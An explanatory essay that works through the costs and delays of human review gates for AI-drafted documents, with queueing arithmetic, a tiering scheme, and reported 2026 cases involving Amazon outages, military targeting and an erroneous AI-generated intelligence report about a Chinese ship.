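A gate delays every document that passes through it, including the large majority with nothing wrong. To decide whether the delay is worthwhile, an institution has to estimate how likely a draft is to contain a serious error, what share of those errors the gate catches, what an error costs if it gets out, and what the review and the delay cost. Without a gate, the average loss per document is the probability of an error multiplied by the loss it causes. The gate saves the share of that loss that it catches, so it pays when:

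error probability × catch rate × loss > review cost + delay cost

### Guidance, a letter and a warning

In an illustrative case, a ministry is about to issue guidance in which a serious error would cost £500,000. The draft has a 2% chance of containing such an error, and the gate has a 60% chance of catching it, a rate between the worst and best results in the experiments with doctors. The gate therefore saves 0.02 × 0.6 × £500,000, or £6,000 on average. If the review costs £240 and a day's delay costs £1,000, the gate saves nearly five times its total cost of £1,240.

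With the same costs, review is not worth the money if the loss from a serious error is below about £103,000. Nor is it worth the money for the £500,000 document if fewer than about one draft in 240 contains a serious error. As models improve, a ministry may reach that point for some kinds of document, but it should judge this from its own error records, not a developer's benchmark.

Another example is a licensing office that writes to businesses about their fees, where a mistake costs £500. The gate saves £6 per letter, so a £240 review isn't worth it. Even a ten-minute check by someone paid £60 an hour costs £10. The office would do better to run automated checks on every letter and have somebody carefully review a random sample. If it sends 20,000 letters a year, reviewing 200 costs £48,000, compared with £4.8 million for all of them.

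At a 2% error rate, the reviewer would find two or three errors in the sample. If a new model raised the rate to 10%, she would find about 12, and the office would learn that its letters were causing £1 million of damage a year instead of £200,000. Sampling suits AI drafts well because a model may repeat the same mistake in every similar case, so one change to the prompt can fix thousands of later letters. The office should also review the prompt and template much more carefully than any single letter, because an error in either could appear in all 20,000 letters and cost £10 million.

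The £500 has to include the mistake's cost to the business as well as the office's cost of correcting it. An institution that counts only its own costs will review too little, because those costs include the delay but leave out most of the losses from errors, which fall on outsiders. A benefits decision with £500 at stake needs more than sampling, since a claimant who misses the rent can lose far more than that.

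For an urgent warning like the pump notice, the delay may cost more than the gate saves. If each extra day with the faulty pumps in use carries a 5% chance of killing a patient, and the regulator counts a death as a loss of £2 million, a day's delay costs £100,000. If a wrong notice would also cost £2 million, the gate saves only £24,000, so it isn't worth a day's delay.

A 15-minute check is worth the delay. The delay costs about £1,000, and the check saves £12,000 even if haste halves the catch rate to 30%. The regulator therefore needs a duty approver who can act within minutes at any hour. It can shorten the wait further by immediately sending the part it is sure of, which is that this model's battery can fail without an alarm, and adding the serial numbers once someone has checked them.

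### What a gate adds to other protections

The loss in the rule is the damage that remains after the institution has done its best to correct the error. If the ministry could reach every reader within an hour and prevent 90% of the damage, the loss would fall from £500,000 to £50,000. The gate would then save £600, about half of what it costs. This supports using a light gate, but only if the ministry has shown in rehearsals that it can reach its readers. Medical journals can't reach theirs reliably, since few of the reviews that relied on retracted trials were ever corrected.

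Similarly, the catch rate should include only errors that no other check would have caught. A second reviewer who raises the total catch rate from 80% to 84% saves £400 on the £500,000 document. That covers her £240 cost but not another day's delay.

### More drafts, longer waits

The sums above mostly assume a delay of one day, but the wait depends on how busy the reviewers are. The simplest model in queueing theory treats the review team as a single desk that handles one draft at a time, in order. Drafts arrive at random, and some take longer to review than others. The average time from arrival to completion, in days, is then 1 ÷ (daily capacity − daily arrivals). For a team that can review 10 drafts a day, this gives:

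| Drafts arriving per day | Average time to completion | Drafts waiting or under review | Smallest loss for which review pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 1 | £37,000 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 | £103,000 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 | £187,000 |
| 9.9 | 10 days | 99 | £853,000 |

The last column uses the same error probability, catch rate and review cost as before, with delay costed at £1,000 a day. A document with £100,000 at stake is worth reviewing in a quiet office but not in a busy one, where the delay is longer.

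Waits grow so fast near full capacity because reviewers can't save idle hours from a quiet morning for a busy afternoon. When reviewers have little spare time, each backlog takes days to clear, and another may start before it has. Above 10 drafts a day, the backlog never clears. Waits in real offices are shorter than in the model if drafts arrive steadily and take about the same time to review, but they still climb steeply near the limit.

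When an office goes from writing five drafts a day by hand to producing 9.5 with a language model, its output nearly doubles, but each draft takes ten times as long to get through review. Officers have little reason to submit fewer drafts, because they notice only the delay to their own. When arrivals rise from 9 a day to 9.5, each extra draft adds about 20 days of waiting across the office: two for itself and 18 for the drafts it delays. At £1,000 a day, that comes to £20,000, more than three times what the review of a £500,000 document saves.

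By the same arithmetic, taking low-stakes drafts out of the queue is very worthwhile. If the office moves 4.5 of its 9.5 daily drafts to sampling, the wait for the rest falls from two days to 0.2. If it instead adds enough help to review 11 drafts a day rather than 10, the wait falls to about two thirds of a day. Either way, reviewers will sometimes be idle, and their managers have to resist filling that time.

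### What reviewers do about a backlog

Reviewers can also clear a backlog by reading faster. If they halve the time they spend on each draft, the team can handle 20 a day, and the wait falls from two days to about a tenth of a day. If the catch rate also halves, to 30%, the number of serious errors that get out in a 250-day year rises from 19 to about 33, and a manager who tracks only waiting times would miss the increase.

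There is little direct evidence from offices that review AI drafts, but in hospitals, busy nurses sometimes skipped double-checks or just added the second signature, which completed the paperwork without the check.

Checking a draft against its sources requires focused work, and reviewers may also have less uninterrupted time for it than before. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports an analysis of 164,000 workers by ActivTrak, which sells work-monitoring software. The analysis found that after workers adopted AI tools, their time on email, messaging and chat more than doubled, while their focused work fell by 9%. The tools may not have caused all of this, because workers who adopt AI may differ from those who don't.

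Repetition is a problem even without a backlog. *Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Fails* (Hembree, 2026) reports that Amazon's top security engineer thinks the usual arrangement, in which a person approves each AI recommendation, is broken for this reason. "Humans are not terribly consistent," the engineer said.

The US military's 2026 campaign against Iran shows how much faster output can be produced than people can check it. In the first 24 hours, software generated hundreds of strike coordinates and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets, according to Military Times, which cites The Washington Post. One target was a school. CNN's sources said that Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had created the coordinates from outdated intelligence. Military Times reported that people who asked whether anyone had verified the target were still waiting for an official explanation.

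The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military had missed a note identifying the site as a school. It also quotes Jack Shanahan, a retired general, who sees no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for these jobs. A list of coordinates differs from a prose document, and without an official account nobody can say whether a hurried check failed or no check was made. Still, the military had sped up target production in a field short of people to check the targets.

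### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

The best-known attempt to add reviewers for AI-assisted work may not have happened as reported. In March 2026, after its shopping site went down for nearly six hours, Amazon devoted its weekly retail technology meeting to recent outages. The Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reported that a briefing note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents". It also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. According to Roytburg, the Financial Times saw two versions of the note, and somebody had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

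Amazon disputes much of this. It says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, none involved AI-written code, and reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI are false. It repeated the last point to Fortune (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). It also says the Financial Times corrected some of its initial claims. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, an article for business leaders, nevertheless presents the extra senior reviews as fact.

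In the one incident that involved AI, an engineer followed wrong advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon calls the cause "unrelated to AI", which understates the tool's role. More usefully, Amazon also says its systems let one engineer's mistake spread further than it should have. Under the cost rule, this explanation concerns the size of the loss more than the lack of a reviewer. A senior engineer who trusted the same wiki might also have approved the change.

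Amazon seems to have added some reviews. NDTV, relaying Business Insider, reported a 90-day "code safety reset" in which engineers had to get two reviews and document their changes before deployment. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* says the reset covered about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers, such as ordering and payments, and was meant to add "controlled friction" while Amazon worked on longer-term safeguards.

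Both accounts could be partly right, because a company can require two reviews for every change to its payment system without a rule about AI. That would be a better policy than the one the Financial Times described, because it puts reviewers where a fault would stop customers from paying, whether a person or an AI wrote the change. A rule for all AI-assisted changes would require a senior engineer to approve even low-risk edits, such as a change to the staff canteen's menu.

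If the reset began in March, it would have ended in June. There seem to be no public figures on how many faults the extra reviews caught or how long they delayed changes. Amazon revised its guidelines for software engineers in October. Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, explains that the outcome matters most, not which tools an engineer used. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*, describes a team in the company's cloud business that took a new AI model from concept to public release in less than a week. Amazon evidently still values speed, but this isn't evidence for or against the reviews.

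### The intelligence report on a Chinese ship

Internal documents can need gates as strict as those for published ones, even if their mistakes cause less public embarrassment. One example is a report that circulated inside the US military in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN story based on anonymous sources, describes the incident. The Pentagon gave CNN no comment.

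According to those sources, an analyst at a special operations command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report. The familiar format apparently made it look like any other report (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*).

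Four sources told CNN that the military made plans to intercept the ship, according to a passage quoted in Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said military planes were in the air. Just before the operation was to begin, officials looked more closely at the report, found that the analyst had used AI, and called off the operation. One source said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war."

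Outsiders can't check that description. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and Menon notes in *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China* that it is also unclear whether the chatbot was commercial or built for the government. Whatever the cargo was, the report needed a strict gate because its readers could send armed people onto another country's ship, and a correction could not have undone that.

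The gate mattered more because the report was secret. If it had been public, shipping analysts, journalists or the Chinese government might have disputed it. Its actual readers had little reason to doubt it, and The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that commanders treated it as accurate.

There was also enough time to check the report. Officials stopped the operation when planes were already in the air. A cargo ship covers perhaps 15 nautical miles in an hour, so an hour's delay to review the report before it circulated would have done little harm. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before. Schuler reports that the military and the intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

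### Sorting documents into tiers

To decide whether a gate is worth the delay, an institution can ask what a reader might do because of the document before a correction arrived, how much loss that would cause, and how much of the loss could be reversed. It can then weigh this against the harm from each hour of delay.

| Tier | Documents | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled | Small loss that the institution can put right, such as a wrong fee in a letter to a business | Automated checks | Careful review of a random sample |
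| Reviewed | Moderate loss, or a larger one that a quick correction would mostly prevent, such as most staff manuals | A colleague compares the draft with its sources the same day | A log of corrections |
| Held | Large loss that is hard to reverse, where a day or more of delay is tolerable, such as most court rulings | Separate checks by people with different expertise, then sign-off on the exact version | A rehearsed plan for withdrawal |
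| Urgent | Large loss, with a high cost for every hour of delay, such as a pump warning or a report that could launch a boarding | Within minutes, a duty approver checks the facts that readers will act on | A full review at once, and a correction if needed |

A document's tier does not depend on whether a language model wrote it. AI drafting may change the probability of an error, and so whether a document near a threshold is worth reviewing, but a wrong dose does the same harm whether a person or a model wrote it. The author should still declare that AI was used. The officials who examined the ship report had to find this out for themselves.

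Some urgent documents allow more than a 15-minute check. If a report could lead to a boarding in six hours, somebody has time to open the underlying intelligence, and the approver should use as much of that time as the operation can spare. The institution should also reserve some reviewers for urgent documents, because even a very short check is useless if the document first waits two days in a queue.

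### Losses are guesses

This rule only requires an institution to judge whether the loss from a wrong document would be above or below a threshold, so it can be used even though, as critics point out, nobody knows what the loss would be. A ministry may not know whether an error in its guidance would cost £300,000 or £3 million, but both are well above the £103,000 threshold. If the best estimate is close to the threshold, using a gate and skipping it cost about the same on average, and a long argument over which is right would probably cost more than making the wrong choice.

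A more serious danger is that people will estimate the usual loss and forget the rare, much larger one. Most false intelligence reports probably waste an afternoon of someone's time. But if one in 1,000 led to a loss of £1 billion, that alone would add £1 million to the average loss per false report. Whoever sets the tiers should therefore consider the worst plausible outcome as well as the likely one.

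An institution may not want to put a price on some losses, such as a death or a wrongful imprisonment. It can put every document that could cause such a loss in the held or urgent tier and use the arithmetic only for the rest. It can also improve its estimates by recording what each correction cost, including to outsiders, and comparing the total with those estimates once a year.

### Staff will choose the easy tier

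Even if an outside board decides in advance which types of document belong in each tier, an officer with a deadline can describe a safety notice as a "product update". The publishing system can make this harder by assigning the tier based on the content and the recipients. A document that contains a dose, a serial number or coordinates would start in a high tier, as would anything addressed to the hospital list or to a command that can launch an operation. The author could raise the tier alone, but could lower it only if someone who does not share the deadline agreed.

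The institution should also check the lowest tier for documents that don't belong there. If 5% are in the wrong tier, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. The people who already review the sample for errors can look for this too, with almost no extra work.

Cautious staff may do the opposite and send everything to the top tier so that somebody else shares the blame. In a busy office, each unnecessary draft adds days to the wait for drafts that could hurt somebody. As the wait grows, other staff are more tempted to call their documents routine. An office where top-tier review takes two hours will probably misclassify fewer documents than one where it takes two days, even if both have the same rules.
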